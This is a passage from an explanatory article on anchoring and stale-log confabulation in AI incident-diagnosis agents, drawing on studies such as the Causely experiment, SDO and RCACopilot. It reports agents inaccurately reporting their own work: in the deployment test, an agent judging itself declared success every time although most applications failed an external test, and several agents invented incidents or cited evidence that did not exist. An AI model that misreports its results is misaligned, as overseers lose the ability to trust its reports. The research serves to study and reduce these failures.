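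The mention of heart failure could still have been informative, since nurses may have written it when the current episode looked like heart failure. Patients with the mention had had the disease for longer, had spent more time in hospital with it and had fewer risk factors for clots. Ly and colleagues adjusted for these differences and compared visits to the same physician, so that a few physicians who rarely test could not produce the result. They repeated the analysis on a smaller sample of closely matched patients and got similar but less precise estimates.

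The study's main safeguard is the 30-day count. If the mention was a real sign of lower risk, fewer of those patients should have turned out to have clots. If their risk had been a third lower, in line with the testing, the 30-day rate would have been about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, a difference of nearly 0.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 points lower to 0.36 points higher, so the data are compatible with a risk up to a fifth lower but hardly with one a third lower.

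This does not settle the matter, because testing need not fall in proportion to risk. If many patients are close to the point at which a test becomes worthwhile, a small drop in risk can justify many fewer tests. The 30-day count could also include clots that formed after the visit, perhaps during a hospital stay, and these could hide a lower risk on the day of the visit. And a patient who told the nurse "it's my heart again" may have told the physician the same, in which case the physician anchored on the patient's own account. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to two critics, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

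An engineer or agent who knows a system's history faces the same problem, and here we can calculate how far a belief should move. Suppose exhausted database connections caused seven of a payment service's last ten slowdowns. If the service hasn't changed much since, an agent that receives an eleventh slowdown alert can reasonably start with a 70% probability of the same cause. It counts the open connections and finds plenty free. Say this reading occurs in 5% of slowdowns caused by exhausted connections, because the count may catch a brief recovery, and in 90% of all other slowdowns. The reading is then 18 times as likely if the cause is something else, so the agent divides the odds of exhausted connections by 18, and the probability falls from 70% to about 11%.

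An agent that still puts the chance at 50% after this reading is anchored, even though its starting point was correct, so we can only detect anchoring by seeing how far a belief moves when evidence arrives. An agent can also go wrong earlier by assuming it knows the cause and never counting the connections, which is closer to what the emergency physicians seem to have done. It can also retrieve the report of one of those seven slowdowns and raise its estimate above 70%, although the count already includes that incident.

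A high starting probability justifies checking a cause first. Google advises its engineers to test the most likely causes first, allowing for the risk that each test poses to the system. Its troubleshooting chapter adds two qualifications to the medical advice to suspect common diseases before rare ones. First, engineers can sometimes eliminate a whole class of failures by design. A single dead disk, for example, is unlikely to slow down a well-designed storage cluster. A tally of incidents from before such a change would overstate how likely that cause is now. Second, several common faults may occur at once and together explain the symptoms, just as a patient can have both heart failure and a clot.

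In Google's case of the slow application, one familiar explanation was wrong and another was close to the cause. The engineers learned that the missing index was a false lead only because they were tracing individual requests to decide which index to add. Next they suspected another common pattern, in which a program takes longer over each request as its list of objects in memory grows. They had seen a small rise in database writes just before the slowdown but had dismissed it as a coincidence. They could not prove the new theory either, but it was close to the actual cause, the pile-up of access-control entries. It helped that they kept measuring after they had a plausible answer.

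### Numbers as anchors in language models

Most laboratory research on anchoring uses numbers, as Ly and Song acknowledged in their reply. In the classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had first seen 65 gave higher estimates than those who had first seen 10. The same method works on a language model, with the advantage that an experimenter can ask it the same question hundreds of times with a high anchor, a low anchor or none.

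Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models for anchoring with 100 questions. For 60 of the questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some value (the anchor), such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then asked for an estimate. They put each question to most models 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, then divided the difference between the two median answers by the difference between the two anchors. For instance, if anchors of 500 and 2,500 produced medians of 900 and 1,700, the score would be 800/2,000, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the anchor had no effect on the median, and 1 means the median shifted by as much as the anchor. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

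In the other 40 questions, the anchor was plainly irrelevant. For example, a model might read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then estimate the weight of a pelican. Here the researchers compared answers with and without the anchor. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and large, meaning a score above 0.4 for the first kind of question or an average change above 20% for the second.

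By this standard, anchors affected between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The smallest model did worst. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, did best at 22% and 25%, followed by GPT-4o at 27%.

Some of this may be sensible behaviour. The researchers chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, and someone who has no idea how many fjords Norway has could reasonably take 2,500 as a hint. An irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, offers no such hint. GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the questions with a related number but only 13% of those with an irrelevant one, although the comparison is loose because the two kinds have different thresholds. Confidence also seems to matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an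 anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the anchoring effect from the probability that a model assigns to every answer from 0% to 100%, without sampling any answers. He compared the average answer when the question contained a low anchor with the average when it contained a high one. Most of the shifts went towards the anchor, but their size varied a great deal among the six models, which were small and old (GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B). Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the question in every possible combination to measure how much the anchor itself contributed. This contribution didn't always match the shift in the answers, so a shift alone doesn't establish how a model used the anchor.

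Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B to find where in the model the anchor has its influence. They ran the model normally, ran it again on a corrupted input, and then repeated the corrupted run while restoring the internal values from the normal run for one word at one layer. If this brings back the original answer, that word matters at that layer. The words of the anchor mattered only in the layers before the middle of the model, where it is still combining words into basic meanings. This suggests that the number affects how the model interprets the question from the start, but the evidence comes from ten questions and one small model.

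The same team tried several remedies on two small models. Asking the models to think carefully slightly raised the share of anchored questions, from 35% to 37% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 43% for Qwen2.5-7B. Giving Llama relevant background knowledge raised its share to 51%. Having the model first set out a standard for its own thinking and then answer on that basis worked best, cutting Llama's share to 25%. On Qwen, the same procedure reduced anchoring on related numbers but increased it on irrelevant ones, so the total barely changed.

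Huang and colleagues saw reasoning as the most promising remedy because the reasoning models had done best. But those models also differ from the others in size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a closer comparison, either pairing reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones from the same four families or switching a single model's reasoning on and off. Seven models answered questions about management decisions by choosing a point on a scale. Anchors shifted the answers of all seven in the same direction as they shift people's answers, by an average of 16% of the scale. Anchoring did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer.

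A one-line instruction to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but the reduction was only about a tenth of the effect and, with five questions, fell just short of statistical significance. Kraishan also found that asking models to reason more often had little effect on how much they reasoned. GPT-5.1 used just under 120 tokens (word fragments) whether it was allowed 1,024 or 8,192, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any question. An agent may reason for much longer than that and can fetch new evidence during an investigation, so these results don't rule out that more reasoning would help it.

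### Fixation in simulated incidents

Anchoring in a diagnosis needs a different measure because a diagnosis is a choice among causes rather than a point on a scale. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring and many other errors in 48,000 simulated failure scenarios. They used six open models, which anyone can download and run, with between 3 and 104 billion parameters. The faults came from recordings of two test systems, one with 24 components and five types of fault, and the other with 60 components and 15 types.

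The researchers wanted to test reasoning, not the ability to search raw data, so they first converted the telemetry into a list of alerts and mapped the dependencies between components. Each scenario had a single fault, and the model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each with a location, a type of fault and the path along which it had spread. The model worked in one of three ways. In the first, it received all the information at once and answered in a single pass. In the second, called ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools that looked up components, alerts and connections. In the third, called Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and revised it after each step.

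The models did poorly. The best, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right location and type together in one of its three hypotheses in at most 36% of runs on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. The models often did better without the alerts from request traces, apparently because with those alerts they fixed on which program had called which and neglected other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

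To study the reasoning itself, the researchers read 30 outputs, drafted a list of errors and refined it over seven further rounds of 20 outputs each. The final list has 16 reasoning failures. GPT-5, which was not among the models under test, then acted as judge and marked the failures in 3,073 runs. Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a thesis on the same experiment, gives the share of runs with each failure:

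| Failure | What the model does | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites alerts or readings that don't exist | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Metric interpretation error | Misreads what a measurement means | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the symptom | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Temporal misordering | Puts a cause after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
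| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link without support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Unjustified instance specificity | Blames one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Picks alerts without a sensible order of priority | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Evidential insufficiency | Relies on evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
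| Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim that later evidence contradicts | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Simulation or role confusion | Treats imagined tool results as real | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Excessive speculation | Speculates at length instead of checking | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Repetition or failure to resume | Repeats its plans without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Anchoring bias | Settles early on one hypothesis and neglects others | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
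| Invalid inference pattern | Commits a logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Internal contradiction | Makes incompatible statements | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculates | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

The judge marked anchoring when a model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. Another sign was planning to examine several components, then looking at one and dropping the rest without a good reason. The rule applied only where the model could explore through tools or written reasoning, so the low figure for single-pass runs doesn't mean that answering at once prevents anchoring. The judge rated severity from 3 to 5, with 5 for anchoring that dominated the analysis and affected every hypothesis.

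This idea is narrower than the psychologists' because it covers only how widely the model searched, not how far its belief moved when evidence came in. Failure to update belief is closer to the usual sense of anchoring, and it was rarer. In practice the two can affect each other, since an agent that never looks for contrary evidence will seldom find any that could change its belief.

Both were among the four failures that most clearly predicted a wrong answer, along with stalled repetition and arbitrary selection of evidence. Runs with any of the four were at least 45% less likely to be correct about the location, the type or the whole hypothesis than runs without it. For example, if 40 in 100 runs without anchoring found the right location, at most 22 in 100 anchored runs would.

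That doesn't establish that anchoring caused the errors. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, anchored more than most and was also the least accurate overall, so part of the link may reflect a weak model doing many things badly. Difficult faults could also produce both a narrow search and a wrong answer. The judge may have added to the link too. Riddell and colleagues instructed it to treat the true cause as context only and not to mark a failure just because the model had missed it, but a judge given the true cause may still be more likely to find faults in the reasoning behind a wrong diagnosis. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the judged runs and reported very high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect). But at the rates in the table, 30 runs would include only about four anchored ones, too few to show that the anchoring label is reliable.

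The choice of models also limits the result. The researchers used open models because companies may want to keep their diagnostic data in-house, but much stronger models now exist. However, Jha and colleagues found that agents running on models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept wrong early beliefs, so the problem isn't confined to small open models. Riddell suggests making a model develop several lines of reasoning before it commits to one, but the experiment did not test this.

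Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the patient's general symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. Similarly, an agent could be shown the alert and the live readings before any precedents, which are past incidents retrieved because they resemble the present one. Hiding precedents altogether would remove the bias but also discard information about how common each cause is. Meta's diagnostic agent Diviner instead uses past incidents only as hypotheses to test.

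The Waterloo experiment can't show whether either approach is needed, because its models never saw a past incident and fixated on hypotheses they had formed from the present alerts. Fixation on a remembered cause might be weaker, since an agent can see that the report is old. It might also be stronger, since the report describes a real failure that somebody has already explained. To measure anchoring on past incidents directly, researchers could test agents on the same fault with and without the old report, much as the physician study compared patients who all had heart failure but whose triage entries differed.

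## An invented incident built from old logs: the Causely experiment

Every scenario that Riddell and colleagues simulated contained a fault, so a model that settled too early on one cause was still right that something had broken. An agent can also settle too early on a cause when the system is healthy, and old logs contain many entries it can mistake for evidence. Stale-log confabulation is building a plausible account of a present fault from log entries left by an earlier event. The software company Causely published an experiment in May 2026 that includes a clear example.

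### A demonstration shop with and without a fault

Causely sells a causal model of a customer's computer system, which maps which programs depend on each other and how trouble in one would show up in the others. The software compares this map with incoming telemetry and keeps a current list of symptoms and likely root causes, which an agent can query instead of working them out from raw logs. To measure how much this helps, the company gave four agents the same questions with and without access to the model.

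The experiment used OpenTelemetry's demonstration web shop, which consists of 24 small programs running on Kubernetes, a system that starts, restarts and moves programs. In one scenario, the experimenters planted a bug that made the payment program reject every transaction. The bug caused no crash or memory shortage, but it disrupted the checkout, accounting and shipping programs. In the other scenario, the shop was healthy.

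Two of the agents, Claude Code and Codex, were general-purpose coding agents that work through a command line. The other two were versions of HolmesGPT, an operations agent with ready-made tools for reading telemetry. Each agent answered six questions about the broken shop and three about the healthy one, once with the model and once without it, for a total of 72 runs.

Two of the three questions about the healthy shop contained a false report. In both, the user claimed to see an alert for a high error rate in the checkout. One asked which services it affected, and the other asked for the root cause. The right answers were that it affected no services and that there was no root cause. The remaining question asked about the shop's health and any active incidents.

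| Agent and model | False incidents, healthy shop, alone | With Causely | Correct answers, broken shop, alone | With Causely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| HolmesGPT, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| HolmesGPT, Claude Sonnet | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

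### A restart 74 minutes earlier

One of Codex's two false incidents came from the question about the root cause. Causely describes the run only briefly, but the reasoning seems to have gone like this:

1. The user reports an alert for errors in the checkout.
2. The checkout's logs contain "connection refused" errors.
3. The product catalogue, which the checkout calls, restarted 74 minutes ago.
4. The restart is therefore the root cause of the checkout errors.

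A computer refuses a connection when no program is listening at the requested address. A restarting program briefly stops listening, so the restart may well explain the old errors. Codex's mistake was to assume that the errors were still happening, as the user had wrongly told it.

Reading the checkout's current error rate would have stopped Codex's argument. If few or no requests had failed in the last five minutes, there was no incident to explain, whatever the older entries showed. The error rate also tests the user's report, not only Codex's theory. A single successful request from the checkout to the catalogue would be weaker evidence, because a program that fails one request in ten usually passes such a test. If the error rate had been high, Codex would still have needed to check whether the catalogue was refusing connections now, since a program that has finished restarting normally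 accepts them again.

The restart's age alone was reason to doubt that the fault was still present. Under the decay formula, with the half-hour average repair time used earlier, a 74-minute-old fault has about a 9% chance of persisting. Most restarts finish much sooner than that. The usual Kubernetes listing shows how long ago a program last restarted, so Codex may well have seen the restart's age without considering what it implied.

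Checking the order of events would not have caught this mistake, since Codex had the restart and the errors in a sensible order. Spurious causal attribution, one of the reasoning failures that Riddell and colleagues list, comes close to describing it but doesn't quite fit, because the link between the restart and the old errors was reasonable and only the link to the present lacked support.

### Two false incidents that did not come from old logs

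HolmesGPT running on Claude Sonnet produced the other two false incidents that Causely describes. In one, the agent tried to test whether the checkout was accepting connections, but the test failed because kubectl, the command-line program for controlling Kubernetes, was not available in the agent's temporary working directory. The agent concluded from this that the checkout was not responding, and described a failure affecting several services.

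Because the failed test was live evidence, the agent needed to ask whether it had reached the checkout at all, rather than how old it was. The error message might have answered this, since a missing command and a refused connection normally produce different messages. Running the same test against a program known to be working would also have helped, because the test would have failed there too.

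In the other false incident, HolmesGPT found real security-certificate errors between the telemetry collector and Kubernetes. It blamed them for the reported checkout errors, although customer orders never pass through that connection. A request trace or dependency map could have shown this. Checking the certificate errors again would not have helped, because even current errors could be unrelated to checkout.

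In all three cases, the agent found something that looked wrong and built an incident around it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, saw similar behaviour on systems that did contain faults. They ran agents on 90 simulated problems, with and without noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as restarts of other programs). Every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure it was looking for. With noise, correct diagnoses fell from 70.0% to 59.3% for Codex on GPT-5.4, and from 72.6% to 62.6% for Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6. In several runs, the agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the noise the agent was pursuing. An unrelated restart can therefore distract an agent from a real fault, as well as lead it to diagnose one that doesn't exist.

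### Why healthy systems can cost more to investigate

Without Causely's model, all four agents used more time and tokens per question on the healthy shop than on the broken one, by factors of 1.4 to 7.2. Claude Code had the largest increase, averaging 348 seconds and 909,000 tokens per question on the healthy shop, 3.8 times the time and 7.2 times the tokens it used on the broken one. The mix of questions doesn't explain the difference, because the two kinds that took the most time and tokens, about root causes and affected services, made up two thirds of the questions in both scenarios.

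An agent that finds a convincing fault can report it and stop. On a healthy system, each normal reading rules out only one possibility, and there is always another log to read. Causely argues that its agents kept searching because the raw telemetry contained nothing to indicate when they should stop. But longer searching did not always lead to an invented fault. Claude Code searched hardest and answered all three questions about the healthy system correctly, so some of its extra work may have been what a careful investigator would do.

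A larger University of Sydney experiment, *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern. The researchers gave three agents written trouble tickets about simulated computer networks. In 72 of the 200 scenarios, the network was healthy and the ticket was wrong. Over three passes, the agents reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the healthy runs in which they gave an answer. They had usually disproved the reported symptom, but kept probing until they found a harmless condition to present as a root cause. The researchers set up each network afresh for every run, so old logs are not the only source of invented faults.

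SADE, the agent with the 24% rate, had playbooks for known families of faults. Claude Code, which had the 11% rate, ran on the same model without them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks gave SADE more ways to find something to blame. The playbooks were more useful when the tickets were vague. After the researchers removed names, addresses and any definite claim about the cause, Claude Code reported a fault in 74% of its answered runs and SADE in 34%. Claude Code also ran out of turns without answering in 49% of its runs on those tickets. Vague tickets give an agent no specific claim to test and reject, such as a fault in a particular connection.

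All three agents had to fill in a field stating whether an anomaly existed, so they could have answered "no". But they also needed a way to decide when they had enough evidence for that answer.

Causely's model supplied such evidence. When it found no fault, it returned an explicit result of no active root cause, and the agent could base its answer on that. An empty search result is much weaker evidence, because the agent may only have searched in the wrong place. Even with the explicit result available, Codex made one error on the healthy shop. The totals for each type of question show that the error was about which services the supposed incident affected.

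The value of a "no active fault" answer depends on which faults the monitoring software can detect. Suppose the software gives this answer for 95% of healthy systems and 10% of broken ones. If an agent starts with even odds that a fault exists, the answer lowers the probability to about 10%. But if the software cannot detect a certain kind of fault, it might also give this answer for 95% of systems with that fault, leaving the probability at 50%. Clark and colleagues planted intermittent disk-read errors, for example, and two agents did not propose checking the disk in any of their runs. A model limited to the application's programs could miss such a fault and lead the agent to stop too soon. The answer should include the time of the check and the parts of the system it covered, so that an agent can distinguish "healthy as of 14:03" from "no data".

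### How much 72 runs can show

Causely chose the bug, wrote the questions and scored the answers, and it sells the product that performed best. It set the scoring rules before collecting the data, which made it harder to score in its own favour. But as of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication.

The sample is too small to establish that Claude Code invents fewer incidents than Codex. Each agent answered three questions about the healthy shop in each condition, so a false-incident rate of 67% means two wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 99%. For an agent with no false incidents, the interval runs from 0% to 71%.

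Combined, the agents reported four false incidents in 12 runs on the healthy shop without Causely's model and one in 12 with it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 16% of the time. Over both scenarios, the agents gave seven wrong answers in 36 runs without the model and one in 36 with it, a result with a corresponding probability of 3%. These percentages are only rough guides because they treat the runs as independent, although the agents answered the same questions.

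The company's headline claim is that root-cause accuracy rose from 75% to 100% on the broken shop, but the table behind the 75% combines both scenarios. Nine of the 12 root-cause answers were correct without the model, and at least one of the three errors, Codex's story about the restart, concerned the healthy shop. The published counts are consistent with an accuracy of either 75% or 88% without the model on the broken shop alone. Across all six kinds of question about the broken shop, accuracy rose from 21 of 24 (88%) to 24 of 24.

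The experiment used small, inexpensive models. Causely estimated the costs of stronger models by applying their higher prices to the token counts from the original runs, but it didn't test how well they diagnose problems. Newer models may invent fewer incidents, but the underlying difficulty is not confined to small models. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) describes Claude as excellent at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation when it looks for root causes.

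One documented case is enough to show that a working agent can mistake old log entries for evidence of a current incident, but the samples are too small to show how often this happens. Causely describes three of the four false incidents that occurred without the model, and only one of those three came from stale logs. There is better evidence that agents use more resources on healthy systems than on faulty ones, because all four agents did so and Tseng and colleagues found something similar. In their test, Claude Code used about four times as many tokens on the vaguest false tickets as on accurate reports of real faults.

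The experiment does not show whether an agent needs a full causal model to avoid such mistakes. The agents without one had access to the same underlying telemetry, so Codex could have looked for recent checkout errors before it explained the old ones. Causely did not test agents with a simple instruction to confirm that the reported problem was still happening, or with a plain list of the alerts currently firing. Either would take far less work than a causal model and might have been enough to prevent the story about the restart.

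## Agents that keep records of past incidents: the Self-Defining Operator and RCACopilot

Codex built its false incident from raw log entries that nobody had explained. A record of a solved incident is usually better evidence, because somebody has already found the cause and tested a repair. An engineer who recognises a fault from experience can go straight to the likely cause. Most diagnostic agents can't, because they discard what they learned from each incident once it ends.

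Many incidents recur. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of online services in which 36.2% of incidents with a written troubleshooting guide happened at least twice. It also cites Microsoft figures in which the right guide cut the average time to contain a serious incident from about 18 hours to 13, although familiar incidents may be easier to begin with. Close precedents are less common than this might suggest. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) found a highly relevant precedent for only 18.8% of incidents, while 10.7% were unique.

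### What the operator writes down

The Self-Defining Operator (SDO), from the University of Washington, is an agent that runs an application on Kubernetes and keeps its own records of how the application fails. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that refers to a missing ConfigMap, a named group of settings in Kubernetes. The first time this happens, the agent has no record to draw on, so it forms a hypothesis, works out what else would be true if the hypothesis were right, and checks the running system for it.

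Once the application is healthy again, the agent writes a playbook and a detector. The playbook explains how to recognise the fault, distinguish it from others with the same symptoms, and repair it. The detector is a short program that looks for the same condition everywhere. In this case, it looks for any program that refers to settings that don't exist. It doesn't use a language model, so the operator can run it continuously with little compute.

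The agent's instructions restrict what it may record. It must describe roles, such as "the affected service", rather than the names from one incident, so that the playbook also fits other programs with the same fault. It may not include a diagnostic step that it didn't run, because an invented step would mislead later agents. A detector must not fire because of a single past restart if the program is now running normally. This last rule would have excluded the restart on which Codex based its explanation.

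An earlier version of SDO, which the same team describes in *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), kept its records short by summarising them in stages. Agents wrote a report on each incident, then distilled the reports into one operations summary. For example, a report that a service crashed because of a wrong database port became a general reminder to check ports and hostnames. Since many incidents share causes, the summary grew more slowly than the collection of reports. The current version merges overlapping playbooks and keeps an index with one line for each. The agent reads the index first and opens a playbook only if its line looks relevant.

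### From an old playbook to a present fault

When the missing-settings fault returns in another program, the operator handles it as follows:

1. The detector finds the condition in two successive checks about ten seconds apart, which rules out most brief disturbances.
2. It names the affected program, the missing settings and the playbooks that may apply.
3. The agent checks that the settings really are missing now and that the playbook's other signs are present.
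4. If they are, the agent applies the repair. If not, it sets the playbook aside and investigates from scratch.
5. The agent keeps working until all the detectors report a healthy system, including general health checks that it did not write.

In the third step, the agent uses the playbook to decide where to look, then checks whether the old explanation fits the current state of the system.

A log also records which detectors fired and which playbooks the agent used. If a detector keeps suggesting a playbook that doesn't apply, the agent can narrow the detector's condition the next time it updates its records.

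### Faster, but hardly more accurate

Li and colleagues used 11 applications to test deployment but only four of them, with between 2 and 41 component programs each, to test incidents. The paper's summary nevertheless reports a 52% cut in resolution time across 11 applications. In the main test, four versions of the same agent, Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, faced the same series of 200 incidents. Each incident consisted of one or more faults based on those in SREGym.

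One version had no memory. Two others kept a full history and a short summary of every past incident. One of them retrieved the five histories with the most similar summaries, and the other read the summaries and chose which histories to retrieve. The fourth version was SDO.

| Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Histories, retrieved by text similarity | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
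| Histories, chosen by the agent | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
| SDO's playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

SDO's lead of 2.7 percentage points over an agent with no memory is too small to establish with 200 incidents. The drop for the agent that chose its own histories is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues read that agent's runs and found that once an early history looked relevant, the agent kept pursuing that history's explanation even when later evidence pointed to a different cause. The experiment by Riddell and colleagues could not test for this anchoring on a remembered cause. Anchoring may not explain the whole drop, since the agent also spent much of its effort reading old records and repeating checks.

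The clearest benefit of SDO's memory was speed. In a separate test, the researchers let SDO learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory and gave it 30 new incidents that repeated known faults in different places. The median time to resolve an incident fell from 584 seconds without memory to 282 seconds with it, which is the source of the 52% figure. Median token use fell from 5.4 million to 2.2 million. Memory did not improve accuracy, as SDO fully solved 18 of the 30 incidents, compared with 19 for the agent without memory.

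Another 30 incidents had causes that SDO had never seen, so any playbook it retrieved was misleading. Detectors suggested playbooks in nine of these incidents, and the agent inspected and rejected every playbook. It solved 17 of the 30 incidents, the same number as the agent without memory, but its median token use was 17.7% higher. SDO therefore saves tokens overall only if enough incidents recur.

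Nine cases are too few to show that the agent is safe from bad precedents. Even if such playbooks misled it a quarter of the time, it would still make no mistakes in nine cases about 8% of the time. These playbooks were also irrelevant rather than outdated. A harder test would use a playbook that was right until engineers redesigned part of the application. Each incident in the 200-incident series began with a new deployment of the same applications, so that test could not show how useful the records remain after such a change.

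In SDO's results on recurring faults, 48% of the playbooks that detectors suggested were relevant, compared with 8% of those that a text-similarity search returned from the same collection. Having the agent read and choose playbooks raised this to 53%, but took a median of 483 seconds instead of 11. About half the playbooks from even the better methods were irrelevant, because different causes can produce the same symptoms. Only a check of the running system can tell those causes apart.

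The deployment test shows the value of an independent live check. The agent had to get each of the 11 applications running from source code. When it judged its own work, it declared success every time, but only four applications passed an external test with simulated users. When a separate agent judged the system's health, all 11 passed, although the average time rose from 46 to 107 minutes.

### A misdiagnosis worth keeping

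Records of mistakes can be as useful as records of repairs. Huang, Lyu and colleagues describe an engineer at a cloud company who received an alert about slow responses. Active database sessions had dropped from 391 to 52, and the database was rejecting connections, so the engineer blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The actual cause was a container (an isolated copy of a program) whose processor use had jumped from 1.6% to 98%. Restarting the container restored the service.

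The engineer wrote down two lessons. The first was that the overloaded container had slowed a remote call, which in turn slowed the responses. The second was that database sessions can rise and fall with load and are not a reliable sign by themselves. When an alert arrived for a different service on 21 June, the engineer this time checked the remote call and the processors first, quickly found the overloaded container and restarted it.

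The engineer would have known to suspect processors from a record of the final cause alone, but the warning also identified tempting evidence to distrust. This is only one case, though, and the cause happened to be the same both times. If the database had failed on 21 June, the same notes could have delayed the right diagnosis.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues built OpsHarness to automate this kind of learning. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, knowledge and working procedures. After each diagnosis, a person tells OpsHarness whether the answer was right and what the cause was. OpsHarness looks for steps that successful investigations share. It also finds the first step in each failed investigation that departed from the truth and proposes a correction, which can be a warning like the engineer's.

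A proposed lesson has to pass two tests. First, it must improve accuracy or lower cost on the cases that prompted it, without materially worsening the other measure. Second, it must not worsen results on a separate set of past cases with varied faults and dates. The system retries a failed proposal up to three times before discarding it.

The researchers tested this with four models on two public collections of faults, using the earliest 80% of cases for learning and the latest 20% for testing. They counted an answer as correct only if the agent's first choice matched the complete recorded cause. The averages were:

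| What the agent had | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| A general coding agent alone | 36.1% |
| The same agent with three similar past cases | 38.4% |
| OpsHarness before any learning | 41.4% |
| OpsHarness after learning | 59.0% |

Distilled lessons helped much more than copies of old cases, which is consistent with SDO's results. The copies raised DeepSeek-V4's score from 20.3% to 30.8% but lowered the score of GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, from 51.2% to 45.3%.

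Accuracy also depended on testing the lessons. In a run through the learning cases, accuracy in the last of 12 batches averaged 83% for the full system, 43% for a version that learned nothing, and 33% for a version that didn't check its lessons against other past cases. In one instance, the version without the check learned from several network faults in a row to give more weight to network anomalies. It then misdiagnosed processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

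OpsHarness can correct or delete a lesson when later investigations contradict it, so an outdated lesson may have to contribute to a failure before anyone notices it.

### RCACopilot's discount for age

Another approach is to trust old incidents less from the start. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, describe an early example, Microsoft's RCACopilot. They tested it on a year's worth of incidents (653) from an email service that delivers about 150 billion messages a day. In that service, 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, so a recent incident was a good guide to what might be happening now.

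When an alert arrives, RCACopilot runs a prepared set of queries for that type of alert, and GPT-4 condenses the results to about 130 words. The system then retrieves five past incidents. GPT-4 picks the one most likely to have the same cause as the current incident, or answers that the current incident is new, and explains its choice for an engineer to review.

To rank the past incidents, RCACopilot multiplies a score for similar text by a discount for the time between them:

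similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + distance(a, b)) × e^(−α|T(a) − T(b)|)

Here a is the present incident and b is a past one. A language-processing program converts the text of each into a list of numbers. The distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, so identical texts have a distance of 0 and a text score of 1. T is the date of an incident, and α sets how quickly the score falls as the gap between the dates grows. Chen and colleagues chose α = 0.3. If the gap is in days, as the use of dates suggests, the score halves for every 2.3 days between the incidents.

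Suppose RCACopilot compares a new alert with three past incidents:

| Past incident | Distance | Text score | Age | Discount | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak match | 4 | 0.20 | 2 days | 0.549 | 0.110 |
| Close match | 0.25 | 0.80 | 10 days | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Identical text | 0 | 1.00 | 365 days | about 10⁻⁴⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁸ |

The recent weak match scores almost three times as high as the close match from ten days ago, although its text score is only a quarter as large. The identical incident from a year ago has almost no chance of being among the five.

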